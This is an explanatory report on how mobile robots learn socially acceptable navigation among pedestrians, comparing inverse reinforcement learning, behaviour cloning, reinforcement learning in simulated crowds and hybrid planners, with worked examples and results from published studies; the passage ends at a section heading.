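A forecast tells the planner what people will do, but someone still has to decide what the robot should care about. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates this from the choices people make. In the maximum-entropy version, which most of the work on pedestrians uses, the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

P(path) = exp(−θ·f(path)) / Z

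Here f is a list of measurements of the path, called *features*, such as how long it takes and how close it comes to other people. θ is the list of weights, and the cost θ·f is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Z is the sum of exp(−θ·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone crossing a lobby has two ways past a pair of friends who are chatting. Going round them takes 10 seconds and disturbs nobody. Going between them takes 5 seconds but scores 2 on a measure of closeness. With a weight of 0.2 per second and 1 per unit of closeness, going round costs 0.2 × 10 = 2, and going between costs 0.2 × 5 + 2 = 3. Since exp(−2) is 0.135 and exp(−3) is 0.050, the probabilities are

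0.135 / 0.185 = 0.73 and 0.050 / 0.185 = 0.27

Under the model, 73% of people therefore go round. This percentage depends only on the difference between the costs, so costs of 102 and 103 would give the same result.

Now suppose that in the recordings 90 people in 100 went round. Their average closeness was 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while the model's average is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. Their average time was 9.5 seconds, while the model's is about 8.7. The fitting procedure changes each weight in proportion to the gap:

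change in θ = step size × (model's average feature − recorded average feature)

With a step size of 0.05, the weight on closeness rises to 1.02 and the weight on time falls to 0.16, which raises the model's share of people going round from 73% to 78%. The procedure repeats this step until the model's averages match the recorded ones, which in the lobby means that 90% go round. These weights also make the recorded paths as probable as this kind of model allows.

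The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would reproduce the recorded averages, but the exponential one adds no preference between paths beyond what those averages require. It also allows for people who are inconsistent, because less preferred paths keep some probability.

### From taxi routes to hallways

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method for drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

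A year later, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to people on foot in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. They attached the costs to features of the surroundings, so the model could forecast movement after the surroundings changed or in a different place.

Crowds raise a further difficulty, because a walker can see only part of one and has to keep revising the route. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) recalculated the features at every time step from what was visible nearby. The features were the density of people, the direction and speed of the flow relative to the walker, and the distance travelled. The fitted weights favoured moving with a flow over moving against it. Over six runs, the planner's path was on average about a third closer to a simulated person's path than the shortest path was. All the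 people came from a crowd simulator that generates movement from a path cost function, so the experiment shows that IRL can imitate a cost function that somebody wrote, but it provides less evidence about real pedestrians.

*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) used recordings of real people and jointly modelled the paths of everyone in an encounter. The same Freiburg laboratory developed this work further in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016), the best-known study in the field.

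Their model assigns a probability to each *composite trajectory*, a set of paths with one for each person and one for the robot. The robot's best path depends on what people will do, and what they do depends on the robot, so the planner predicts their paths and chooses the robot's together by finding the most probable composite trajectory.

The model has two levels. The first covers discrete choices, such as which side to pass on and whether to cut through a group. If people in the recordings mostly pass on the right, the fitted weight reflects that, and nobody has to write a keep-right rule. The second level covers the exact path, with five features added up over the whole encounter:

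- travel time
- squared acceleration
- squared speed
- one over the squared distance to other people
- one over the squared distance to the nearest obstacle

Nobody can list every possible curve through a hallway, so the fitting procedure estimates the model's averages from a random sample of probable paths.

### What Kretzschmar and colleagues tested

For training data, the team recorded four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 m. The participants walked between numbered spots to read and memorise newspaper articles, which distracted them from how they were walking, and they set off at a shared signal so that their paths kept crossing. This gave 81 composite trajectories. A second dataset, from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance, added 71 more.

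The learned model predicted people's positions over the next few seconds more accurately than the social force model or a reciprocal-avoidance method related to ORCA, even though the team had refitted both of those to the same data. The test used encounters held back from training, and every method was given each person's final position in advance, which a robot would have to guess.

The team then asked ten people to watch 40 animated encounters each, drawn equally from four sources, and say whether humans or a computer had produced the movement.

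| Source of the paths | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues' model | 68% |
| Kuderer and colleagues' 2012 model | 40% |
| Social force model | 35% |

Observers took the model's paths for human about two thirds of the time, a statistically significant lead over the other two algorithms. They took real paths for human 11 points more often, but with about 100 judgements per source, some of that gap could be chance. The observers were also watching animations, and they might have judged the same path differently if a robot had been driving it toward them.

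The team's tests with a real robot used a motorised wheelchair. In one run, two people walking abreast blocked the hallway, almost the same corridor problem that opened this report. The model predicted that they would make room, so the wheelchair kept going, and they moved aside. In another run, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the wheelchair had been heading for, so the wheelchair replanned and went round the other side. These runs demonstrated single encounters, without ratings from the people involved.

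The team also tested planners in simulation, using ten recorded scenes in which a pair of pedestrians dodged a third person in a hallway. The planner took the third person's place. The learned planner kept an average minimum distance of 0.34 m and was never blocked. A conventional planner with constant-velocity prediction kept an average minimum distance of only 0.16 m when its safety distance was set to 0.2 m. With a safety distance of 0.8 m, that average rose to 0.38 m, but the planner had to stand still 60% of the time.

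This comparison is biased in favour of the learned planner. The recorded pedestrians had moved aside for a real person, and in the simulation they repeated those movements whatever the planner did. This was bound to make a planner that relies on people making way look good. Baghi and Dudek evaluated their own method similarly, replacing one pedestrian in a recording with a simulated robot. They also note that modelling everyone's paths jointly, as Kretzschmar and colleagues do, doesn't scale to a few dozen people.

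### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning skips the cost function and trains a network on recorded pairs of sensor readings and demonstrator actions, so that it learns to produce the action directly from the reading. Nguyen and colleagues used only ten recorded walks to train a network that turned laser scans into a forward speed and a turning rate. They ran it on a four-wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot, and both avoided obstacles, though the team reported no success rates.

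Small errors can accumulate in a cloned policy because its own actions determine what it senses next. Suppose the operator always drove down the middle of a corridor. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the robot drifts toward the wall. The operator never drove there, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back. The next command is then more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts farther.

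Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the length of the run. For example, a policy that makes 20 decisions a second makes 200 in a ten-second run. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations, and mistakes don't affect later decisions, it averages 0.2 mistakes per run. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. The average is then about 19 wrong decisions per run, or about 70 if the run is twice as long.

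Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy the following year. The policy controls the robot, the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the robot got into, and the developer adds those answers to the training data. This works with a hired operator but not with recordings of passers-by. A planner with a learned cost function is less exposed to the problem because it can search for a way back from the wall, if its learned costs are sensible there.

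### Two collections of demonstrations

The two datasets that come up most often in this work record different kinds of demonstrator. *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) records people driving robots by remote control. It contains 8.7 hours of data in 138 trajectories, covering 25 miles, from two differently built robots on the University of Texas at Austin campus. The average speed is about 1.3 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. The data include the operators' commands, so a developer can clone them directly.

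The SCAND team trained a policy this way and tested it with people in two situations. Participants found it more socially compliant and safer than move_base, the original ROS navigation software. That is a fairly weak baseline, because standard move_base treats a person like any other obstacle.

Nguyen and colleagues thought remote control too expensive to cover the variety of everyday encounters. They also pointed out that nobody knows how much an operator walking behind a robot changes the way people react to it. For their dataset, MuSoHu, they put the robot's sensors on a helmet and had people wear it while walking. At publication it held about 20 hours and 100 km of walking in 300 trials by 13 people, on the George Mason University campus and around Washington. In many places the same walk appears three times, at a casual, neutral and hurried pace, so that a model can learn how haste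 changes the distance people keep.

Collecting data with a helmet is cheap, but the data differs from what a robot would record. The wearer moves on legs rather than the wheels most robots use, and the sensors sit higher than they would on most robots and bob with every step. The data also contains no commands, so the team had to work out the walker's speed and turning rate from successive positions.

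Both datasets are small by the standards of machine learning, and their coverage is uneven. In MuSoHu, the label for walking against oncoming foot traffic appears 210 times, the one for lift rides 15 times, and the one for waiting in line only 5 times, although queueing was one of the unwritten norms the team wanted robots to learn. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, a survey from December 2025, still found that real-world datasets lacked scale and diversity of social interactions.

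Another dataset from the same month, *MUSON* (2025), reuses MuSoHu's recordings from streets, shops, libraries and other everyday places. It pairs scenes with a labelled action and a line of reasoning, and experts checked that the action and reasoning agree. Each example covers a single moment, with no long-term goal or history of instructions. A model trained on these labels learns behaviour closer to what people approve of than it could learn from raw footage.

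### Learning to wait at a door

Early IRL needed a person to choose the features. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Fahad, Chen and Guo did this in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, using a large open dataset of pedestrian paths. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) also gave the network an overhead image of the scene, along with the robot's goal and the movements of the robot and the person. The network outputs a map of how desirable each 10 cm cell is for the robot at that moment.

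The team tested a robot at a simulated doorway too narrow for two. The robot approached from one side, and a simulated person who never backed off approached from the other. Human experts gave 15 demonstrations as training data. The team then tested 13 new combinations of start and goal positions in the same room, running each five times.

ORCA alone, following the shortest path, got stuck face to face with the person in ten of the 13 combinations. The team also wrote an explicit rule for when the robot and person have barely moved for ten seconds. The robot goes back to where it started, waits for the person to pass and tries again. This rule and a standard version of deep IRL each succeeded in about 82% of runs. The standard version sometimes got stuck in parts of the room that the demonstrations didn't cover, which is similar to the problem with behaviour cloning. Kathuria and colleagues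 added artificial demonstrations from nearby starting points and a term that smooths the map, which raised the success rate to about 92%.

The learned robot also waited out of the way before any standoff developed. With the rule, the robot took roughly 30 seconds longer to reach its goal. Much of that delay comes from the particular rule, under which the robot spends ten seconds detecting a deadlock and then retreats to an arbitrary spot. In two of the combinations, that spot was in the person's way. An engineer could probably have removed some of the delay by telling the robot to wait beside the door, but someone would have had to think of that for this door and then find another fix for the next awkward place. That is essentially Kathuria and colleagues' case for learning. Their evidence comes from one simulated room with one simulated person.

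### What people still write by hand

Learning from demonstrations still leaves many decisions to the developers, most obviously which features to use. Kretzschmar and colleagues' five features include distance to other people but not whether the robot is approaching from behind. If pedestrians react differently to a robot approaching from behind, the path-level model can't represent that difference, however much data it gets.

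Kathuria and colleagues avoided choosing features of that kind, but they made other design choices. Their smoothing term imitates the buffer that engineers put around obstacles in a costmap. They used a three-second threshold to distinguish deliberate stops in a demonstration from brief pauses. The learned map only supplies a path to follow, while ORCA, a hand-written method, handles collision avoidance.

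Developers also choose whom to imitate. The SCAND team trained a network to identify which operator was driving the robot, and took the result as evidence that there is more than one socially compliant strategy. A policy trained on all the operators blends their styles, while one trained on a single operator inherits that person's habits. Kathuria and colleagues say they rely heavily on good demonstrations, and that "good" is hard to measure and differs from task to task.

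Designers must also decide whether a robot should imitate people. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) noted that most IRL work on navigation assumes a robot should behave much like a human to be socially acceptable. They used IRL only to predict how a person would respond to the robot, and wrote the robot's objectives separately.

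Nguyen and colleagues also set the walkers' destinations in advance and picked places and times with many encounters, such as just after a class. This is a sensible way to collect interactions, but the resulting averages describe busy places around Washington. A supporter of learning can fairly answer that a rule writer makes all these choices too, and must also pick the numbers in the rules.

### When several cost functions fit

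The main technical objection to IRL is that different sets of costs can explain the same behaviour. In the lobby, 90% of people went round the conversation. The model reproduces that figure whenever going between the friends costs about 2.2 more than going round, and many pairs of weights produce that difference. Three of them are shown below, with the forecast each gives for a larger lobby, where going round adds 10 seconds instead of 5.

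| Weight on time, per second | Weight on closeness | Go round, 5 s longer | Go round, 10 s longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 90% | 77% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 90% | 6% |

The recordings from the first lobby are not enough to distinguish these rows, but in the second lobby one robot would nearly always go around the people talking and another would nearly always drive between them.

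Ziebart and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in 2008. In earlier versions of IRL, setting every weight to zero could fit any behaviour, because it made every path equally good. Under maximum entropy, a model with zero weights predicts that half the people go each way, which the recordings contradict. Ziebart and colleagues also note that if the demonstrator's true cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a model that matches the recorded averages is guaranteed to perform as well as the demonstrator on that cost, even if its weights are wrong.

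This is a good answer for the first lobby, where all three rows do equally well. It doesn't carry over to the second, because nobody has matched any averages there. More varied data helps. If the recordings also covered the larger lobby and 77% of people went round there, only the middle row would fit both lobbies.

When the fitting procedure described earlier uses only the first lobby and starts from weights of 0.2 and 1, it stops very near the top row. A robot with those weights would accept a detour of almost any length to avoid a conversation. An engineer who looked at the two weights would see the zero and suspect a gap in the data. When the cost function is a neural network, as in the doorway study, there is no such number to check, so developers have to find the mistake by testing the robot in scenes missing from the recordings.

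## The case for practice in simulated crowds

Developers can use a simulator to create scenes that recordings lack or rarely include. MuSoHu's 20 hours of recorded walking contain five labelled cases of waiting in line, but a developer whose robot queues badly can simulate thousands more overnight. In reinforcement learning (RL), a simulated robot moves among simulated pedestrians, receives rewards and penalties defined by its developers, and gradually changes its policy to increase its total reward, so nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour.

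Supporters also value the speed of RL policies, which do most of their computation during training. Planners that compute everyone's paths together, such as Kretzschmar and colleagues', repeat that computation at every decision. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their policy took 8.7 milliseconds on average to choose an action on a desktop processor.

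### One round of practice

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, developed SARL, a policy that later researchers often use for comparison. Its *state*, the information it works from, consists of the robot's velocity, size, preferred speed and distance to its goal, plus the position, velocity and size of each person. It doesn't include people's destinations. Its *actions* are 80 velocities: five speeds in each of 16 directions. The reward at each step depends on d, the smallest gap between the robot and any person:

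- −0.25 for a collision
- −0.1 + d/2 if d is under 0.2 m
- 1 for reaching the goal
- 0 otherwise

Later rewards count for less. For a robot that prefers to move at 1 m/s, the program multiplies a reward t seconds away by 0.9^t, so a goal 8 seconds away is worth 0.43 now. A neural network, the *value network*, estimates this discounted total for any state. Training goes as follows:

1. The value network first learns from 3,000 runs by ORCA.
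2. The simulator places people around a circle 4 m in radius, each heading for the opposite side, and the robot has to get through.
3. For each of the 80 actions, the program adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that would follow. The robot takes the action with the highest total. Early on, it makes half its choices at random instead, and later a tenth, so it can discover manoeuvres that ORCA never showed it.
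4. The program stores each step, draws 100 stored steps at random, and corrects the network's estimates using the rewards that followed.

Suppose the network valued a state at 0.40. The robot moved for a quarter of a second, passed someone with a gap of 0.1 m, and reached a state worth 0.42. The penalty was 0.05, so a better estimate for the first state is

−0.05 + 0.9^0.25 × 0.42 = 0.36

The program lowers the estimate from 0.40 toward 0.36, and the robot becomes slightly less likely to enter such states. SARL's reinforcement learning ran for 10,000 episodes and took about 10 hours on one desktop processor.

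### Rules inside the reward

The robot learns how to earn the reward, but people write the reward as a set of explicit rules. SARL's closeness penalty applies only below 0.2 m, less than half the 0.45 m of Hall's intimate zone. Beyond 0.2 m, the robot earns no extra reward for leaving more room unless doing so helps it avoid penalties later.

Even with the collision penalty, the reward can favour risking a collision to save time. Suppose the robot can reach its goal in 8 seconds by squeezing through a gap, or in 9 seconds by going round. Going round is worth 0.9^9, or 0.39. If a collision ends the run and the chance of one is p, squeezing through is worth about 0.43 × (1 − p) − 0.25p. The two options are equal when p is about 0.06. A robot that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore accept a 6% chance of hitting someone to save one second, which a hospital would be unlikely to approve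 as a written rule.

Some developers raise the penalty. In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. Relative to the goal reward, that penalty is eight times as large as SARL's, and it lowers the acceptable risk in the example to about 2%. They also gave 2 for every metre of progress, so a collision cancelled the reward for ten metres. RL developers therefore have to choose weights, just as someone writing a cost function for a planner does, but their weights shape the policy during training, so changing one afterwards means training again.

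### Teaching a robot to keep right

Chen, Everett and colleagues argued that rules are easier to write this way, because it is hard to specify exactly how people steer round one another but easy to specify what counts as a violation.

In one set of experiments, simulated agents learned a shared policy through rewards for arriving quickly without collisions. Some conventions emerged without any rule. For example, two similar agents passed each other on the right, but agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. A version trained with four agents tended to keep right when passing and to overtake on the right, which mixes the two human conventions.

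So the team added penalties for being on the wrong side. The passing penalty applies when the robot is more than 3 m from its goal and an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to the robot's right. The penalties for overtaking and crossing use similar zones. None of the penalties specify when or how sharply the robot should turn. The team then compared the policies with ORCA on 200 random simulated encounters.

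| Agents | Method | Extra time to goal | Average smallest gap | Right-handed passing | Right-handed overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ORCA | 0.46 s | 0.13 m | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | RL, no side penalty | 0.27 s | 0.19 m | 90% | 37% |
| 2 | RL, keep-right penalty | 0.31 s | 0.20 m | 98% | 83% |
| 4 | ORCA | 0.86 s | 0.13 m | 54% | 52% |
| 4 | RL, no side penalty | 0.44 s | 0.18 m | 67% | 38% |
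| 4 | RL, keep-right penalty | 0.46 s | 0.18 m | 88% | 70% |

"Right-handed" overtaking here means overtaking on the left, as drivers do in countries that keep right. The penalty produced this convention and added a few hundredths of a second to the robots' travel time, but they still arrived sooner than with ORCA. The average gaps were also close to 0.2 m, the separation the team had written into the reward.

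The penalty zones didn't have to be precise. Making them 30% smaller increased training from 700 episodes to 1,250 but produced much the same policy. Larger zones could make training unstable. But a penalty only creates a preference. With four agents, 30% of overtaking was still on the wrong side, partly because the robot was trading the convention off against time. Moving such a robot to a country that keeps left would mean retraining, which took about nine hours for the four-agent policy.

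The team then ran the keep-right policy on a real vehicle in a busy campus building, at about walking pace. The vehicle drove to ten successive goals, on average more than 50 m apart, among students and tourists who were not part of the experiment. About ten people a minute came within 2 m of it, roughly 70 in all. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. This is better evidence than most of this research offers, but the team did not test another planner on the same route or ask the pedestrians for their opinions.

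### Weighing a crowd

The 2017 policy took a fixed number of neighbours as input. SARL handles any number by using attention, the weighting method that the Human Scene Transformer also uses. For each person, the network calculates a score from that person's state, the robot's state and a coarse map of who else is nearby. It then converts the scores into weights, so three people scoring 2, 1 and 0 receive 67%, 24% and 9%. The network uses these weights to combine the information about everyone and estimate the value of the whole scene. Someone 3 m away who is walking towards the robot can therefore receive more weight than someone standing 1 m to the side.

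Chen, Liu and colleagues tested navigation methods in 500 random crossings where the simulated people couldn't see the robot. SARL completed all of them. An earlier reinforcement learning (RL) policy that handled people one at a time did worst of the RL methods, and ORCA did badly because it relied on people to do half of the avoiding.

### The 2025 benchmark

*Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison so far. The study ran three hand-written planners (ORCA, the social force model and the dynamic window approach) and six learned planners through six kinds of simulated scene. Four of the learned planners were RL policies. One worked from laser scans, one from people's positions and one from predicted paths, while the other used SARL's attention network. The fifth learned planner switched between ORCA and the attention policy, and the sixth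 was a behaviour-cloned copy of the attention policy.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Static obstacles only | No planner collided. Hand-written planners such as ORCA usually reached the goal, but slowly. Learned planners were faster overall but sometimes ran out of time more often. |
| Doorway | Learned planners were safer and had fewer collisions. |
| Corridor | The two groups were about level on success, efficiency and distance. |
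| Intersection | Learned planners succeeded more often, especially the one with prediction. |
| Open space, random movement | Learned planners succeeded more often and moved more smoothly. Hand-written planners were faster but collided more. |
| Open space, movement based on recordings | Learned planners were safer and equally fast. |

The planner with prediction had the highest success rate and speed overall. Alyassi and colleagues describe the individual scenarios in words and plot averages across them, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size. The learned planners' lead is more impressive because the hand-written planners had the full map and everyone's exact position.

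The cloned policy allows a rare direct comparison between copying and practice, because it had the same kind of network as the attention policy but learned from 35,000 of that policy's successful runs. It did well in open spaces but struggled in tight ones. One would expect this if successful runs contain few examples of getting out of trouble, since the attention policy had got into trouble many times while practising.

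There are three reasons to be cautious about using the benchmark as evidence against rules. The learned planners were trained in the benchmark's simulator, with extra training in the scenarios where they performed worst. Its simulated people mostly followed ORCA or social forces, and only one of the six scenarios drew on recorded pedestrians. The hand-written planners were also a fairly weak selection, because the dynamic window approach assumes that people stand still and none of the three was an MPC that plans ahead with a forecast. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) report in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* that an MPC with constant-velocity prediction outperformed recent end-to-end policies in their group's earlier work.

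All nine planners in the benchmark also came close to people. Each planner's average smallest distance was under 0.4 m, inside Hall's intimate zone. Some of this is unavoidable in a crowd, but the learned planners did best at reaching the goal without collisions, and simulated people can't report discomfort.

### People who give way too easily

A policy can only learn how people respond to robots if the simulated people respond realistically. Poddar and colleagues describe an experiment by Mavrogiannis and colleagues in which every simulated agent followed ORCA except one, which made no attempt to avoid the others. That agent was safer than the ones that followed ORCA.

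Simulated pedestrians that run ORCA give way too readily. They make almost the whole sidestep for a robot that doesn't avoid them, just as a robot running ORCA does for an inattentive pedestrian. If the reward favours a quick arrival, the robot can learn to drive straight at people because they always move in simulation, whereas a real pedestrian looking at a phone may not. Poddar and colleagues also cite work by Fraichard and Levesy, who showed that standard simulators make people omniscient and all alike, and that this produces movements that would be unsafe on a real robot.

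One remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people, which Liu and colleagues did to stop their policy from learning to force everyone to yield. Their robot had to cross a 12 m square with up to 20 people who avoided one another but not the robot. ORCA reached the goal in 69% of these runs, although it wrongly assumed that people would help avoid collisions with the robot, and an earlier RL policy reached it in 64%. The team's full method, which adds predictions of people's paths, did better than both, so practice in simulation can help even when people don't avoid the robot.

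But making the robot invisible to the simulated people causes the opposite error. Alyassi and colleagues warn that policies trained this way become unrealistic and too conservative. If the pair walking down the middle of the corridor at the start of this report always gave way in simulation, the robot would learn to keep driving, whereas it would learn to retreat if they couldn't see it, because they would walk straight into it. The reward could be identical in both cases, so the developer in effect chooses the robot's behavior by choosing how the simulated people react.

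Real reactions lie in between and depend on the robot's size, shape and way of moving, but simulators rarely represent these effects. Alyassi and colleagues list 13 end-to-end methods and the simulated crowds they trained in. Five used crowds of agents that learned together, four used ORCA or social forces, two used obstacles moving at constant velocity, and two used other crowd models. Eleven of the 13 methods had run on a real robot, but only in demonstrations.

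### What developers do now

*RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines copying with practice. Its policy takes camera and depth images and a goal, and produces a path for the next 3.84 seconds. The policy first learned by copying 94 km of simulated driving by ORCA, by an RL policy and by human operators, in a ratio of 6:3:1. RL then refined its ability to avoid collisions, yield, merge with a flow of people and go round groups.

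In each round of refinement, the policy generates 16 paths for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This fails if the policy never generates a good path. For example, a robot that has never waited at a crossing won't generate a path that includes waiting, so training can't reward it. Pang and colleagues therefore steer the paths toward the desired skill during training, then train the policy to produce such paths without the steering. They scored 819,200 candidate paths in total.

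People still write much of the scoring by hand. The closeness penalty is at its maximum when the robot's centre is within 0.45 m of a person's and zero beyond 1.2 m, the same distances as Hall's two inner boundaries. The robot also loses reward for coming within about 0.65 m of the circle around a conversation. For yielding, a script specifies when the robot should wait and when it should set off again. Engineers put the same kinds of rule into costmaps and behaviour trees, but here the developers apply them during training, and the finished policy contains no list of them.

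The team tested the result in 600 simulated runs, in a warehouse, a hospital and an office that it had not trained in.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RANGER | 63.3% | 14.7% |
| X-NavDP, the most successful outside policy | 53.0% | 28.0% |

Practice through reinforcement learning cut collisions by about two fifths, a substantial gain. RANGER still collided in about one run in seven, and one in five in the crowded office. The comparison included only learned planners, so it doesn't show whether a hand-written planner would have done better.

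On a real robot, RANGER yielded at a doorway, went around a group and completed a 110 m patrol through corridors and outdoor areas without human help. X-NavDP also completed the patrol, but Pang and colleagues judged several of its movements risky. They compared the two using video and recorded paths and did not report ratings from the pedestrians.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated pedestrians don't fully respond to the robot during RL, so the robot may not learn to negotiate for space. They also say that people designed the objectives for each skill and the system did not discover social norms from human behaviour. Better graphics and more natural body movements have not removed the problem that Liu and colleagues tried to work around in 2022.

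### Trying it on people who haven't been told

The next experiment should repeat the benchmark among uninstructed people. One robot would alternate between a learned policy, ORCA and a well-tuned MPC on the same route, with the same sensors and speed limit. Researchers would record collisions, near misses and how far people went out of their way, and ask some of them afterwards how the encounter felt. In a building as busy as the one where Chen, Everett and colleagues drove their vehicle, about 600 people an hour would come within 2 m, so ten hours would give each planner about 6,000 encounters.

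A doorway would be the most informative place to test the planners with real people, because people have to negotiate who goes first there and learned planners had a clear advantage at doorways in simulation. If that advantage held, training in simulated crowds would have prepared the robot for real ones. Losing it would probably mean the policies had learned patterns specific to the simulator.

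## The case for combining learned judgement with fixed limits

Developers can use different planners for different encounters. A hospital robot spends most of its time in clear passages or passing one person with room to spare, and a geometric planner handles that well. Occasionally it meets something harder, such as a queue across a doorway. Supporters of a combined system would use a learned model for the hard cases and impose limits it cannot override, such as a speed cap or a minimum distance. If the model selects a poor action, the robot may be awkward or rude, but it should not hit anyone.

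This argument depends on geometric planners handling most encounters acceptably. Raj and colleagues tested this in 2023, and their study raised questions that apply to most later work on combined systems for social navigation.

### How often a plain planner matches a person

Raj and colleagues needed a definition of compliance that a program could check, so they compared a planner's path with the one a person had taken. The human paths came from SCAND, the campus recordings of people driving robots by remote control. For a given moment in a recording, they took the operator's path to a point 10 m ahead and gave a planner the same destination. They called the plan compliant if the *Hausdorff distance* between the two paths was below a threshold.

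To find this distance, take every point on the planned path and measure how far it is from the nearest point on the operator's path. Then do the same in the other direction, from the operator's path to the plan. The largest of all these measurements is the Hausdorff distance:

H(A, B) = max { max d(a, B) over points a in A, max d(b, A) over points b in B }

If the operator drove straight ahead and the plan swings 0.8 m to the left at one point, the Hausdorff distance is 0.8 m, even if the paths match everywhere else. Measuring in both directions, from the plan to the operator's path and from the operator's path to the plan, matters because a plan might follow the operator's path exactly but stop after 6 m. Every point of the plan is then on the operator's path, but the end of the operator's path is 4 m from the plan, so the Hausdorff distance is 4 m.

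The team ran four geometric planners on their default settings. One, move_base, gives people no special treatment. The other three account for people: a version of move_base with a social costmap layer, a planner that weighs human comfort as people move over time, and CoHAN, which plans for robot and people together. All four performed similarly, but move_base did best, with a plan within 1 m of the operator's path in over 80% of scenarios.

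In roughly 5% of scenarios, the geometric planners' paths were more than 3 m from the operator's. The researchers looked at 50 of these cases and found that many required reasoning that a geometric planner doesn't do. In one, the robot had to approach a waiting line carefully and expect people to make room. In another, it had to let someone on its left pass before edging forward.

On SCAND recordings held back from training, a behaviour-cloned policy trained on SCAND matched the operators' driving more closely than move_base did. But it did much worse than move_base in the staged laboratory encounters mentioned earlier, which included head-on approaches, crossings and people to follow.

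### A gate between two planners

Raj and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that runs move_base by default and switches to a cloned policy when a *gate* predicts that move_base will do badly. The gate is a classifier, a learned model that sorts situations into two groups. Training it takes three steps:

1. Run move_base on the SCAND scenarios and measure the distance between each plan and the operator's path.
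2. Label each scenario "compliant" if that distance is within the threshold and "non-compliant" otherwise.
3. Train the gate to predict the label from the sensor readings, and train the cloned policy on the non-compliant scenarios alone.

In playback, the hybrid did about as well as the better planner on each test set, which was the cloned policy for familiar recordings and move_base for laboratory recordings.

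The hybrid needed more rules to run on real robots. To stop it switching rapidly back and forth between planners, the team made it count the gate's recent outputs and switch only when enough of them agreed. If the robot came within a set distance of an obstacle, move_base took over immediately for a set number of seconds. The team chose these numbers by experiment for each robot and location, so the hybrid still needed the hand-tuning that critics of explicit rules complain about.

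They then compared the three methods on a wheeled Jackal robot at George Mason University and a four-legged Spot at the University of Texas at Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario, meeting each method five times and rating it after every run. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Robot and encounter | move_base | Behaviour cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
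| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid scored highest in four of the six rows and slightly below move_base in the other two. At the Jackal's intersection and doorway, the gate mostly left move_base in control, so participants were rating nearly the same behaviour for both systems. Their scores there still differ by 0.08 and 0.19, which suggests that gaps of this size mean little.

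The Jackal's head-on encounter is the best evidence for the hybrid. The robot passed very close to the person when it used move_base. With the cloned policy, it avoided the person but couldn't get back on course, and it approached the wall until a researcher stepped in. The hybrid used the cloned policy to move aside early and move_base to reach the goal.

The team found statistically significant differences among the three methods, but their test compared all three at once, so it doesn't show that the hybrid beat each of the others.

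### What closeness to a demonstration misses

The figure of over 80% supports a narrower claim than "geometry is socially compliant in most encounters", because a plan counts as compliant if it stays close enough to the operator's path. Suppose an operator drives the robot past a bystander at 1.2 m and the planned path passes at 0.4 m. The paths are 0.8 m apart, so the plan counts as compliant at a threshold of 1 m, even though it takes the robot into Hall's intimate zone.

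The Hausdorff distance also ignores time. If the operator waited for someone to cross and then drove on, a plan to drive straight through without waiting can have a distance of zero. A compliant plan can also fail because it passes a pillar on the opposite side from the operator. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's choice may not be the only compliant one.

Playback also has the problem seen in Kretzschmar and colleagues' simulation, where the recorded people could not react to the planner. Each test starts from the position the operator had reached, so the planner's earlier decisions have no effect on later tests. The ratings don't have these problems, but they cover only three staged encounters. In those, move_base scored between 2.66 and 4.08, a wide range for a planner that supposedly needs help in only a small minority of cases.

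The results therefore show that a plain planner often chooses roughly the same route as a person. This is still useful to a developer who wants a learned model to handle only the hard cases, because that design needs some evidence that hard cases are a minority.

### Learning where to aim

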